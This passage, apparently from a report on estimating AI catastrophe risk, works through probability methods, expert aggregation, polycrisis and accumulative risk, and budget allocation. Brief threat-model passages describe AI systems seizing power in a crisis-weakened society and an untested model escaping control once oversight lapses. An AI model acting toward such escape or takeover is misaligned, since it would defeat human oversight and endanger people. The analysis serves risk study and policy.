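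Correlated safeguards also affect the estimates that go into the total. Suppose the team studying general-purpose systems gives a dangerous system a 40 per cent chance of appearing, and each of two safeguards a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the safeguards fail independently, the risk from this source is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 10 per cent. If they always fail together, it is 20 per cent. An assessor who learns that safeguards share a weakness should therefore raise the estimate for each source they protect against before considering how the sources overlap. The total may well go up, even though dependence between sources with fixed probabilities tends to lower it.

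### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Written formulas become hard to follow when there are several shared conditions, so engineers draw them as diagrams. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Its branches meet at an "OR" gate where any one of several causes is enough, and at an "AND" gate where all of them must occur. An event tree works forwards from an initial event, such as a burst pipe, through the success or failure of each safety system. According to Jackson and colleagues, a 1975 study of US nuclear reactors was the first to use both methods on a large scale to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

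A fault tree for the three-source example has "at least one catastrophe" at the top, above an OR gate with three branches. Each branch ends in an AND gate whose two inputs are the arrival of advanced AI and the failure specific to that source. "Advanced AI arrives" therefore appears three times. An assessor who treats these as three separate events gets 38.8 per cent. If she marks them as the same event, she can move it to the top of the tree, so that a catastrophe requires advanced AI and at least one of the three failures. She then gets the correct total of 33.2 per cent.

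Fault trees suit necessary conditions, but many risk factors only make an outcome more likely. A Bayesian network can represent such factors. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the more realistic version of the example, "advanced AI arrives" has arrows to all three sources. The table for applications gives 15 per cent with advanced AI and 5 per cent without it.

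An assessor can also use the network to reason backwards from evidence. Suppose that an application has caused a catastrophe and she doesn't know whether advanced AI was involved. The probability that it has arrived rises from 50 per cent to

(0.50 × 0.15) / 0.10 = 75%

The risk from owners' power then rises from 15 to 22.5 per cent, and the risk from general-purpose systems from 20 to 30 per cent. These risks rise because the first catastrophe is evidence of a condition that makes the others more likely, even if it did not cause or encourage them.

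Both methods need more information as the list of risks grows. Each of n risks can pair with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting any pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

Five risks form 10 pairs, ten form 45, and the 18 risks from the survey form 153. Doubling the number of risks roughly quadruples the number of relations someone has to estimate.

Even knowing the probability that each pair of sources will both cause a catastrophe may not be enough to determine the total. If each pair among the three sources were independent, the chance that all three cause a catastrophe could still be anything from 0 to 1.5 per cent, and the total anything from 38.5 to 40 per cent. This range is narrow, but describing every possible combination of 18 risks would take 262,143 probabilities. An assessor needs far fewer if the risks are linked only by a common cause, such as the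 arrival of advanced AI. If the 18 risks are independent once she knows whether it has arrived, she needs only 37 probabilities, one for its arrival and two for each risk.

Bayesian networks have limits too. Jackson and colleagues note that the probability tables can grow exponentially. A yes-or-no variable with three such variables pointing to it needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a network can't directly show that a race between companies may cause an accident, which may lead to regulation, which may slow the race. To include this, a modeller needs a separate copy of each variable for each year, so that this year's race affects next year's regulation. The modeller then has to find probabilities for all the copies.

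### The 2026 workshop on risk models

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to discuss which of these methods suit AI. The discussion covered cyberattacks, biological and other unconventional weapons, and some forms of loss of control, but not concentrated power.

Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues describe as "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. If an attack needs both abilities and each has a 50 per cent chance of being good enough, the attack succeeds 25 per cent of the time if they are independent, and up to 50 per cent if they rise together. But every dependence that a modeller adds needs its own number, and in some cases that number is too uncertain to make the dependence worth modelling.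 Jackson and colleagues regard this as a strong reason to keep models small. They report that some participants doubted whether extra detail is worthwhile when data are poor, because it may only make the answer look more accurate than it is.

**Coverage** is the other main weakness. No model can include every scenario, and nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help someone choose between two safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sometimes lets plant operators account for an item missing from their model with a deliberately high estimate, but it warns that such estimates exaggerate some contributions and can hide the important ones. When the calculated risk is already close to the permitted level, the NRC also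 expects a more convincing argument that an omission is unimportant.

Leaving out a source and wrongly treating sources as independent are errors that can cancel out by luck. If the assessor in the three-source example forgets applications and treats the other two sources as independent, she gets 32 per cent, close to the 33.2 per cent for all three when their common cause is taken into account. A plausible total is therefore not evidence that the method is sound.

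The participants increasingly agreed that the field will need several models. One reason is that different decisions need different models. A regulator deciding whether a system exceeds a risk limit may need a cautious upper estimate, while a company choosing between safeguards needs a model that shows where each one would interrupt an attack. The other reason is that nobody knows which structure is right. Climate scientists and epidemiologists often average the results of several models, giving more weight to those that seem likely to predict well.

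An assessor could do the same with the three sources. Suppose that she gives the common-cause model a 50 per cent chance of being right, independence 30 per cent, and the greatest possible overlap 20 per cent. Her total is

0.50 × 33.2 + 0.30 × 38.8 + 0.20 × 20 ≈ 32%

The three results range from 20 to 38.8 per cent, so the total depends heavily on the structure used. Jackson and colleagues add that models can disagree about the size of a risk and still agree on which safeguard reduces it most, which may be all a decision requires. Such agreement is more convincing if the models were built on different assumptions, because models that share an assumption, such as that their inputs are independent, could agree closely and all be wrong.

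### Pessimistic experts and dependent events

People who give a high probability to one catastrophe often give high probabilities to others. This pattern may only reflect differences between the people, so it does not show that the catastrophes are dependent.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives an example from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption. The third of participants who worried most about AI gave 0.14 per cent, and the third who worried least gave 0.01 per cent. A link between AI and natural catastrophes is unlikely to explain this fourteenfold difference. Clancy suspects that the experts are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general. If he is right, an assessor has a reason to lower some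 experts' estimates, but no evidence about how often the events would coincide.

Some of this correlation has causes other than temperament. Clancy also notes that people who expect more danger from AI tend to expect more from biological weapons, which is less surprising because progress in AI may well make such weapons easier to produce. Survey answers alone don't show how much of a correlation comes from a shared cause like this and how much comes from general pessimism.

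Disagreement between experts also complicates the arithmetic. Suppose that an optimist gives the three sources 2, 5 and 10 per cent, a pessimist gives them 18, 25 and 30 per cent, and both consider the sources independent. The averages are again 10, 15 and 20 per cent, which give a total of 38.8 per cent if treated as independent. But the optimist's total is about 16 per cent and the pessimist's is about 57 per cent, which average to just under 37 per cent. The two results differ because events that every expert considers independent usually become dependent when the experts' probabilities are averaged, a general result described in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017).

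Sources of AI risk can be dependent in an assessment because the assessor doesn't know which expert to believe. If one catastrophe happened, she would trust the pessimist more and think the other catastrophes more likely, so her uncertainty about the experts works like a common cause. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when a plant has two valves of the same type and nobody knows how reliable that type is. If one valve fails, that is evidence that the other may be unreliable too, even if the two share no power supply or maintenance crew. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this the "state-of-knowledge correlation" and wants it included in the calculation unless the operator can show that its effect is negligible. For AI, the simple remedy is to calculate each expert's total and then average the totals.

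To find out whether experts believe that the events themselves are dependent, an assessor has to ask them directly. She can ask each expert for the probability of a catastrophe from general-purpose systems, and then for the same probability assuming that owners' power has caused one. A pessimist who answers 30 per cent both times considers the two independent. Someone who believes in the common cause from the example would go from 20 to 40 per cent, because a catastrophe caused by owners' power would show that advanced AI had arrived. If an expert's answer rose from 20 to 30 per cent, the overlap would be 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent, and the total for these two sources would be 20 + 15 − 4.5 = 30.5 per cent. If most answers rise, she can ask the experts what condition they had in mind and add it to her model.

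## When one source makes another more likely or more harmful

A common cause, such as the arrival of advanced AI, can make two catastrophes more likely even if neither affects the other. One catastrophe can also make another more likely or more harmful. If an AI-assisted cyberattack puts a country's hospitals out of action for a month, an epidemic in that month will kill more people, so preventing the cyberattack would also save lives in the epidemic. When two catastrophes only share a cause, preventing one leaves the other as likely as before.

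### Bales's polycrisis argument

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI could cause a polycrisis bad enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He assumes that at the start no single group dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system pursues its goal without limit. So someone who doubts that AI would ever seek power can still take the argument seriously. The argument has three premises.

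The **HARMS** premise is that AI will cause several distinct harms. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. He admits that anyone can lengthen such a list by splitting its entries, for example by counting disinformation spread on Mondays and on Tuesdays as separate harms. The premise therefore requires a division that is natural and useful. It is the best supported of the three premises, since several of the harms are already happening.

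**INTERACTION.** Together, the harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do in isolation. Some pairs interact directly, as when hackers steal the knowledge needed to build a weapon. Bales relies more on a general mechanism, in which some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest:

- Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated attacks and accidents can use up the money, staff and attention that other problems need. At its peaks, Covid left the UK's health services with little spare capacity.
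- Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated homes may not notice the damage, although they hold much of the power to stop it.
- Disinformation can keep people from agreeing on what the problem is.

Bales supports these points with research on inequality, disaster fatigue and the collapse of past societies. This research makes the mechanism believable, but it doesn't show how strong the mechanism would be for AI.

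**CATASTROPHE.** The combined harm will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three ways this could happen. Power may become so concentrated that the people who hold it can keep it indefinitely. People may hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody is in charge. Or AI systems may seize power. This would be easier in a society already in crisis, where AI systems might already hold much of the power and so need less ability to take the rest. People would also be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response.

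This premise needs much more support than the others. Suppose three harms of 10 units each add up to 60 units when they interact. INTERACTION is then true, but 60 units is far below the threshold for an existential catastrophe if that threshold is 10,000. Bales calls all three routes speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to investigate, as NASA studies how a space mission could fail.

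He also sets aside interactions that reduce harm. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other accidents. Leaving these out is reasonable in a study of how things could go badly wrong, but an assessor estimating a probability has to include them.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways an existential catastrophe could come about. A decisive risk is that of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. (In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may lose their influence without any collapse.)

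In the decisive case, one AI system grows unchecked and reaches into almost every part of society. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage a few areas, such as banking or the news. The damage spreads between areas that depend on one another, and each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

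An assessor who looked only at the trigger would record this catastrophe as a cyberattack. If she had estimated the danger of cyberattacks from how today's societies cope with blackouts, her estimate would be too low, because this attack does its worst damage through weaknesses that already existed. Assigning the scenario to one source still avoids double counting, but the estimate for that source has to account for the state of the world when the attack happens.

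The story is a thought experiment, and it gives no reason to prefer one probability over another. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, which is weaker than claiming the two are equally likely. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea of accumulative risk to the effects of everyday AI use. It also describes its scenario as illustrative, and argues that such risks get less attention because no single event makes them visible.

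### Do societies recover between shocks?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so trouble in one region quickly reaches the others, as Covid did. This answers only half of the objection, because although Covid spread quickly, most economies were growing again within two years.

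*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses radiocarbon dates from 16 regions to trace 154 population downturns over 30,000 years. Where downturns were more frequent, populations resisted later ones better and recovered from them faster. This is evidence against the idea that repeated shocks must weaken a society. Survivorship bias may explain part of the pattern, because only populations that survived one downturn could have another. Recovery was also slow and often incomplete. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 86 per cent ended with activity still below its starting level.

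Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, found a pattern closer to Kasirzadeh's. They counted the trees that people in what is now the southwestern United States felled for building each year between about AD 500 and 1300. Before four of five major transformations, the fluctuations in building grew larger and took longer to fade, a sign that a society is recovering more slowly from disturbances. Bad harvests alone don't explain the timing, because some earlier harvests had been worse without leading to a transformation. Most of these transformations, though, were changes from one way of life to another.

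A simple model illustrates the two sides' disagreement. A society starts with 100 points of capacity to respond to trouble. Each shock removes 20 points, and the society regains 4 points a year. If shocks come every five years, it recovers completely between them. If they come every two years, it regains only 8 points each time, and the eighth shock, 14 years after the first, uses up what is left. Slower recovery has a similar effect. At 3 points a year, a society hit every five years regains only 15 of the 20 points between shocks and gradually declines.

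The objection therefore succeeds if recovery keeps pace with the shocks, and AI might help it do so. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI could make disaster forecasting, monitoring and response faster and more accurate. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy developed better safety standards over time. They add that institutions can improve and still fall behind if the demands on them grow faster.

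The objection is weaker against Bales's second premise than against a simple count of shocks, because the premise concerns harms that slow recovery itself. An assessor could test the premise by tracking how long hospitals, banks and power companies take to restore normal service after attacks of similar size. If that time grows over several years, the accumulative view gains support, and if it shrinks, she should lower her estimate. Past recovery is much less reassuring about a decisive catastrophe, which by definition leaves no chance to recover.

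### A chain through all three sources

Harm can pass from applications to owners and then to general-purpose systems. One possible chain has four events:

1. Attackers use AI to shut down a power grid or kill a large number of people.
2. The government declares a state of emergency and gives itself wider powers.
3. It uses those powers to buy surveillance and defence systems quickly from the few companies that can supply them, and comes to depend on those companies.
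4. Because it can't afford to lose them, it stops insisting on outside tests of their most advanced models. A system that would have failed such a test goes into use and escapes control.

The most direct evidence is for the link from attacks to emergency powers, although this evidence concerns terrorism in general, not attacks that use AI. Securing Europe, a historical research project, gives the example of US President George W. Bush, who declared a state of emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely, and a state of emergency generally led to substantially more government repression. Governments were less likely to declare one in an election year, perhaps because they expected it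 to be unpopular.

It is less clear whether the law can break this link. The same researchers' *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022) found that governments were more likely to increase repression after attacks if the constitution gave them more discretion in emergencies. But their *Much Ado about Nothing?* (2025) concluded that the attacks themselves, rather than legislation or constitutional limits, drive governments' responses. An assessor should therefore be wary of applying one country's figure to another.

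These findings don't extend to the owners of AI. More repression may increase sales for companies that sell surveillance systems, but higher sales alone don't give those companies power over the government. Kasirzadeh mentions that Poland used the Pegasus spyware against civil society groups, which is evidence that an elected government will use such technology against its critics but leaves open whether the supplier gained any influence. Better evidence would come from comparing government contracts before and after emergencies, to see whether companies that won work without competition kept it once the emergency ended.

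The last link, from the owners' power to weaker oversight, is plausible for two reasons. A ministry that relies on a company's models has a motive to overlook their faults, and a regulator busy with attacks has less time to test them. Bales's account of exhausted capacity supports the second reason, and Covid is a partial precedent. But a frightened government might instead use its emergency powers to inspect AI companies more closely or to halt a dangerous project.

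A long chain adds little risk if its links are weak. Suppose the attack has a probability of 10 per cent, and that the next three steps (emergency powers, dependence on the owners, and weaker oversight) have probabilities of 50, 30 and 40 per cent, each given the one before. All four then happen with a probability of

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.6%

If weaker oversight raises the risk of losing control from 10 to 20 per cent, and oversight would otherwise have stayed strong, the chain adds only 0.06 percentage points to that risk. If each of the three later steps had a probability of 80 per cent, it would add about 0.5 points. An assessor should therefore find out how likely each step is to lead to the next before giving a vivid story much weight. Other events could also weaken oversight without any attack.

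### Why the total can miss compounding harm

Suppose catastrophe A has a probability of 10 per cent. Catastrophe B has a probability of 15 per cent if A does not happen and 30 per cent if A happens first. The table uses 1,000 equally likely futures to compare this case with one in which A has no effect on B.

| Outcome | A has no effect on B | A doubles the risk of B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 765 | 765 |
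| Only A | 85 | 70 |
| Only B | 135 | 135 |
| Both | 15 | 30 |
| **At least one** | **235** | **235** |

The chance of both catastrophes doubles from 1.5 to 3 per cent, but the chance of at least one stays at 23.5 per cent, the same as if the two were independent. A makes B more likely only in the 100 futures where A happens, and the total already includes all of those. Fifteen of them now have two catastrophes instead of one, which doesn't change the number of futures with at least one.

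Expected harm does change. If each catastrophe kills a million people, expected deaths rise from 250,000 to 265,000. A might also make B more harmful, for example by disabling hospitals. If B kills 3 million people when it follows A, expected deaths rise to 325,000, while the chance of at least one catastrophe is still 23.5 per cent.

An assessor can still add expected losses together but, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, has to take the other events into account when estimating each one. An assessor who estimates B as if A could never happen gives it a 15 per cent probability and a million deaths, and so gets the original total of 250,000.

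The comparison with independence depends on which probability she starts from. B's overall probability is now

0.90 × 15% + 0.10 × 30% = 16.5%

If she takes this figure and wrongly assumes that A and B are independent, she gets a total of just under 25 per cent, which is too high.

Now let A be a lesser harm, such as a long power cut that kills far too few people to meet the endpoint. Only B counts towards the total, and A raises it from 15 to 16.5 per cent. A team that studies B alone, and assumes that the power stays on, will report 15 per cent and miss the difference. In general, if the lesser harm has probability a and multiplies the risk of B by k, the overall risk is

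(risk of B without A) × (1 + a(k − 1))

Frequent harms therefore matter more than rare ones with the same effect. If the power cut had a probability of 60 per cent, the risk of B would be 24 per cent. As with a risk factor, the increase is already part of the risk of B.

### Multipliers without data

The doubling in this example is invented. Anyone who publishes a claim that one AI risk doubles or triples another should show where the number came from. Kasirzadeh writes that researchers still need methods for calculating how smaller risks combine and amplify one another, and Bales gives no figure for the strength of the interactions he describes. A precise multiplier that isn't based on cases or expert estimates is a guess, and multiplying a carefully researched probability by it gives a result no more reliable than the guess.

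Even a multiplier based on data may not measure cause and effect. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) found that countries already under a state of emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. Suppose that attacks happen in 40 per cent of years of civil war and 5 per cent of years of peace, whether or not there is an emergency. If 60 of 100 emergency years are war years, compared with 20 of 100 other years, attacks will happen in 26 of the emergency years and 12 of the others. Emergencies would seem to more than double the risk, although they had no effect on it.

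Applying several multipliers together can also give impossible results. If three lesser harms each double the risk of B and all three happen, a 15 per cent risk becomes 120 per cent. Doubling the odds instead avoids this. The odds are the probability that B happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so they start at 15 to 85. Doubling them three times gives 120 to 85, or a probability of about 59 per cent. This method still assumes that the third harm has as strong an effect as the first.

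An assessor without data can use experts' conditional estimates and check how much their disagreement changes the overall risk. Some experts might think that A would halve the risk of B because governments would respond with stricter rules, while others think A would quadruple it. The overall risk in the original example would then be between about 14 and 19.5 per cent. The assessor can report that range, along with the experts' reasons for expecting A to raise or lower the risk of B.

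## Comparing sources and deciding which to reduce first

Sources of AI risk can be ranked by how likely they are to cause a catastrophe, how much harm they do on average, how much they add to the total risk, or how little they cost to reduce. Expert rankings by average severity level use a fifth measure. The table uses the same independent risks of 10, 15 and 20 per cent as before, which give a total risk of 38.8 per cent, and adds invented death tolls and costs.

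| Source | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Fall in the total if removed | Fall in the total for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10% | 2 million | 200,000 | 6.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Owners' power | 15% | 10 million | 1.5 million | 10.8 points | 0.7 points |
| General-purpose systems | 20% | 5 million | 1 million | 15.3 points | 1.5 points |

General-purpose systems are the most likely source and add the most to the total. Owners' power causes the most expected deaths, and applications are the cheapest to reduce. The last column assumes that $100 million would cut the probability by 3 percentage points for applications, 2 for general-purpose systems and 1 for owners' power. A minister who hears that something is "the top AI risk" should therefore ask which column the speaker means.

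### How much each source adds to the total

A source's contribution is the total with that source minus the total without it. Without applications, the total would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 per cent, so applications contribute 6.8 percentage points.

The three contributions add up to 32.9 percentage points, which is 5.9 less than the total. The difference is the chance that at least two of the three sources each cause a catastrophe. Removing only one source would not prevent a catastrophe in those cases, so they are not counted in any source's contribution.

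The philosopher Toby Ord discusses such effects in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. *A critique of The Precipice*, an online essay that faults other parts of Ord's method, praises this mathematics for bringing out counterintuitive results. One such result is that removing a source lowers the total risk by more once the other sources are gone. If a government removes applications first, the total falls by 6.8 points. Removing owners' power next lowers it by 12 points, and removing general-purpose systems last lowers it by 20, for a combined reduction of 38.8. If the government removed applications last, that step would lower the total by 10 points instead of 6.8.

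If the shares must add up to the total, an assessor can split each shared future equally among the sources that cause a catastrophe in it. This gives shares of 8.35, 12.85 and 17.6 points. These shares suit a pie chart, but they overstate how much removing one source alone would reduce the total.

The most likely source always contributes most to the total risk when sources are independent, but it may not when they are dependent. Suppose that in 1,000 equally likely futures, applications cause a catastrophe in 100, owners' power in 150 and general-purpose systems in 200. Applications never cause one in the same future as another source, but owners' power and general-purpose systems both do so in 130 futures because they share a cause. Removing general-purpose systems then prevents catastrophe in only 70 futures, while removing applications prevents it in all 100, so the least likely source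 contributes most. If one catastrophe triggers another, its contribution also includes the catastrophes it would have triggered.

Ranking by contribution treats all catastrophes as equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an online reference entry, explains that this is usually reasonable for existential catastrophes, because extinction and permanent collapse both fall so far short of what humanity could achieve. It gives two exceptions. A future full of extreme suffering could be much worse than extinction. Some technologies, including AI, add to the risk but may also help humanity reach its potential, and a ranking by risk alone ignores that benefit. The assumption is much weaker when a catastrophe is defined by a threshold such as a million deaths.

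### What a reduction costs

Governments can seldom remove a source completely. If sources are independent, lowering one of them by a small amount lowers the total by

reduction × chance that no other source causes a catastrophe

Cutting the risk from applications by one percentage point therefore lowers the total by 0.68 points, and cutting the risk from general-purpose systems by one point lowers it by 0.765. These figures are close, so in this example the cost of a one-point cut matters more than which source is cut.

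The source that is cheapest to reduce may change as money is spent. The first $100 million might pay for obvious repairs to medical software, and the next $100 million for repairs that prevent far less harm. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* describes what this means for a policymaker with a fixed budget and diminishing returns: if the best plan spends something on every risk, an extra dollar does equal good on each of them. Otherwise, moving money from one risk to another would improve the plan. A funder can test a plan by comparing what the last million spent on each source achieved.

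Often nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce. For that case, Ord proposes a "principle of proportionality", under which the world should spend on each risk in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. Of every $100 million, about $21 million would go to applications, $33 million to owners' power and $46 million to general-purpose systems. The rule applies to the world's total spending, so a single foundation should look at what others already fund and try to bring the total closer to these proportions.

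*A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord gives no justification for the rule, and that the rule's apparent original source offers it only as a conjecture. The essay also argues that some risks are plainly easier to reduce than others. Biologists understand pandemics fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and policy, whereas researchers don't yet know how to make superintelligent AI safe. This objection is valid but incomplete, because ignorance about a problem can also mean that cheap solutions remain undiscovered. A rough estimate of the cost of reducing each source, with a wide range, is better than assuming that the cost is the same for all three.

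### How people divide a budget

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a budget among independent risks and tested whether people find it. They assume that humanity has to survive every risk, so the quantity to maximise is a product:

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

Here s is the chance of surviving a risk if nobody spends anything on it, and v is the share of the budget spent on it. The addressability, a, is how much spending the whole budget on that risk would raise the chance of surviving it.

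Spending a small amount of money v on a risk with survival probability s and addressability a multiplies overall survival probability by 1 + va/s. The money therefore does the most good on the risk with the lowest ratio s/a. Spending on that risk raises its ratio, and once it reaches the next-lowest ratio, further money should be split between the two risks.

For example, suppose that humanity has a 20 per cent chance of surviving one risk and a 30 per cent chance of surviving another, and that spending $100 million on either would raise its survival chance by 50 percentage points. Dividing each survival chance by that gain gives ratios of 0.4 and 0.6, so the first $20 million should go to the more dangerous risk, raising its survival chance to 30 per cent. Splitting the remaining $80 million equally raises both to 50 per cent. The chance of surviving both risks then rises from 6 to 25 per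 cent, compared with 21 per cent if all $100 million goes to the more dangerous risk.

Elga and colleagues give a more surprising case, in which the chances of surviving two risks are 4 and 40 per cent. Raising the 4 to 9 per cent does more good than raising the 40 to 80, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6 per cent (9% × 40%) instead of 3.2 per cent (4% × 80%). The 5-point improvement does more good because it more than doubles the chance of survival, while the 40-point improvement just doubles it.

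The study's 2,072 participants were Americans recruited online who had passed a check that they were following the task. Each played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk and divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. The researchers prepared 120 such problems, and each participant in the first experiment solved six.

**People divided money more evenly among the risks than the best allocations did.** The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets all the money and about 1.10 if three risks get equal amounts. The best allocations averaged 0.83 and people's averaged 1.03. Participants gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but they gave too little extra to those that humanity was least likely to survive. Their choices fit a simple model in which people consider survival and addressability separately instead of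 taking the ratio of the two. For that model to imitate the best allocations, the weight on survival had to be almost four times what people gave it, but the weight on addressability only about a quarter higher.

A second experiment tested whether the wording had caused the poor allocations. One group saw each project's effect described as a gain in the chance of survival instead of a fall in risk. Another group saw the same description plus the factor by which the whole budget would multiply the chance of survival, which left them much less to calculate. Neither version improved the allocations. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59 per cent of that group failed the check, compared with about a third of the others.

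Elga and colleagues therefore recommend showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of a list of projects to compare one by one, though they did not test this. They acknowledge that policymakers might do better than the public, and that real projects usually have diminishing returns, which the experiment left out. Diminishing returns favour a more even split, so the habit of splitting evenly, which lowered participants' chances of survival in the experiment, may do less harm in practice.

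The study's problems also used survival chances as low as 1 per cent. In an online discussion, a commenter calculated that humanity's initial chance of survival in the paper's illustration was below 0.1 per cent. The commenter argued that adding up the reductions is accurate enough when every risk is 10 per cent or less. Elga agreed that the effect is modest in that case. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 per cent, raising the lower one slightly does 10 per cent more good than raising the higher one by the same amount. If the lower chance is 80 per cent instead, raising it does about 24 per cent more good. Elga added that Ord makes a similar point about very small risks in the appendix to *The Precipice*.

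For the three AI sources in the example, reducing the largest risk by one percentage point is worth 12.5 per cent more than reducing the smallest by the same amount. An error in estimating costs can easily be larger than that difference. The formula matters much more to someone who thinks, as Soares does, that AI is more likely than not to cause an existential catastrophe.

### Why the top-ranked estimate is probably too high

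Suppose that all three sources have a risk of 15 per cent, and that each team's estimate is typically off by 5 points in either direction. One estimate will be highest by chance, and if the errors are normally distributed, it will average about 19 per cent even though no team is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse. A source usually ranks first partly because its risk is large and partly because its estimate is too high. Similarly, the lowest estimate tends to be too low.

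The optimizer's curse shrinks as the sources' true risks move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. If the true risks were 1, 5 and 40 per cent, errors of 5 percentage points would hardly ever change which source came first. The curse also applies to solutions, so a funder who picks the safeguard with the highest estimated benefit per dollar should expect it to do less than estimated.

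The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice may still be right even though people expect too much value from it. Similarly, the top-ranked source of risk can deserve its place even though its percentage is too high. But if some estimates are much less reliable than others, the order can be wrong as well.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The assessor moves each estimate towards the average for risks of that kind, and moves the unreliable estimates furthest:

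corrected estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

where w = t² / (t² + e²)

Here t is how far true risks typically lie from the average, and e is the typical error of the estimate. Suppose comparable risks average 10 per cent and t is 4 percentage points.

| | Original estimate | Typical error | w | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative source | 20% | 6 points | 0.31 | 13.1% |
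| Well-studied source | 18% | 2 points | 0.80 | 16.4% |

The correction reverses the order. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which risks are comparable enough to average. An assessor who compares superintelligence with asteroids will lower the estimate for superintelligence to almost nothing, while one who compares it with earlier cases in which a more capable group met a weaker one may raise the estimate.

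titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applies the idea to extinction with a computer simulation. The blogger assumes 100 threats, most of them tiny, and estimates that are often wrong by a factor of 100. The threat that came first was typically overestimated about 60,000-fold, and with only ten threats the factor was still around 1,000. In another version, half the threats were well studied and half speculative. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but was really only a quarter as dangerous. For comparison, Ord put the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war.

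The simulation is a good reason to distrust a ranking that mixes asteroids with superintelligence. But its enormous factors depend on an assumption nobody can check, that errors are far larger than most of the real differences between threats. titotal acknowledges this and says the argument is most likely to fail in its assumed distribution of true risks. The simulation also treats errors as independent. If one pessimistic expert overestimates every threat, the numbers are too high but the order may be right.

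If the average is disputed, an assessor can ask a new group of experts to estimate the top-ranked source again, without telling them how it ranked. The new group's errors didn't affect the ranking, so their estimate avoids the upward bias that comes from selecting the highest estimate. It can still contain mistakes that both groups share.

### Measures that lower one risk and raise another

Restricting access to strong AI models keeps them from criminals, but it also concentrates power in the few people who own them. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), releasing a model gives more people a chance to misuse it, but it also helps researchers with little money study its safety and reduces this concentration of power.

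If the risk from applications is 10 per cent and a restriction would cut it to 6 per cent, the effect on the total risk depends on how the restriction changes the risk from the other two sources.

| Effects that the assessor includes | Applications | Owners' power | General-purpose systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 15% | 20% | 38.8% |
| Less misuse | 6% | 15% | 20% | 36.1% |
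| Less misuse, stronger owners | 6% | 19% | 20% | 39.1% |
| The same, and fewer people able to lose control of a model | 6% | 19% | 18% | 37.6% |
| The same as the third row, but fewer outsiders finding faults | 6% | 19% | 22% | 40.6% |

A team that studies only misuse will report an improvement of 2.7 points from the restriction. But the restriction increases total risk if it raises the risk from owners' power by more than about 3.6 points without changing the risk from general-purpose systems. Nobody has measured these effects, so the table can show which estimates a decision depends on but not whether restrictions are wise.

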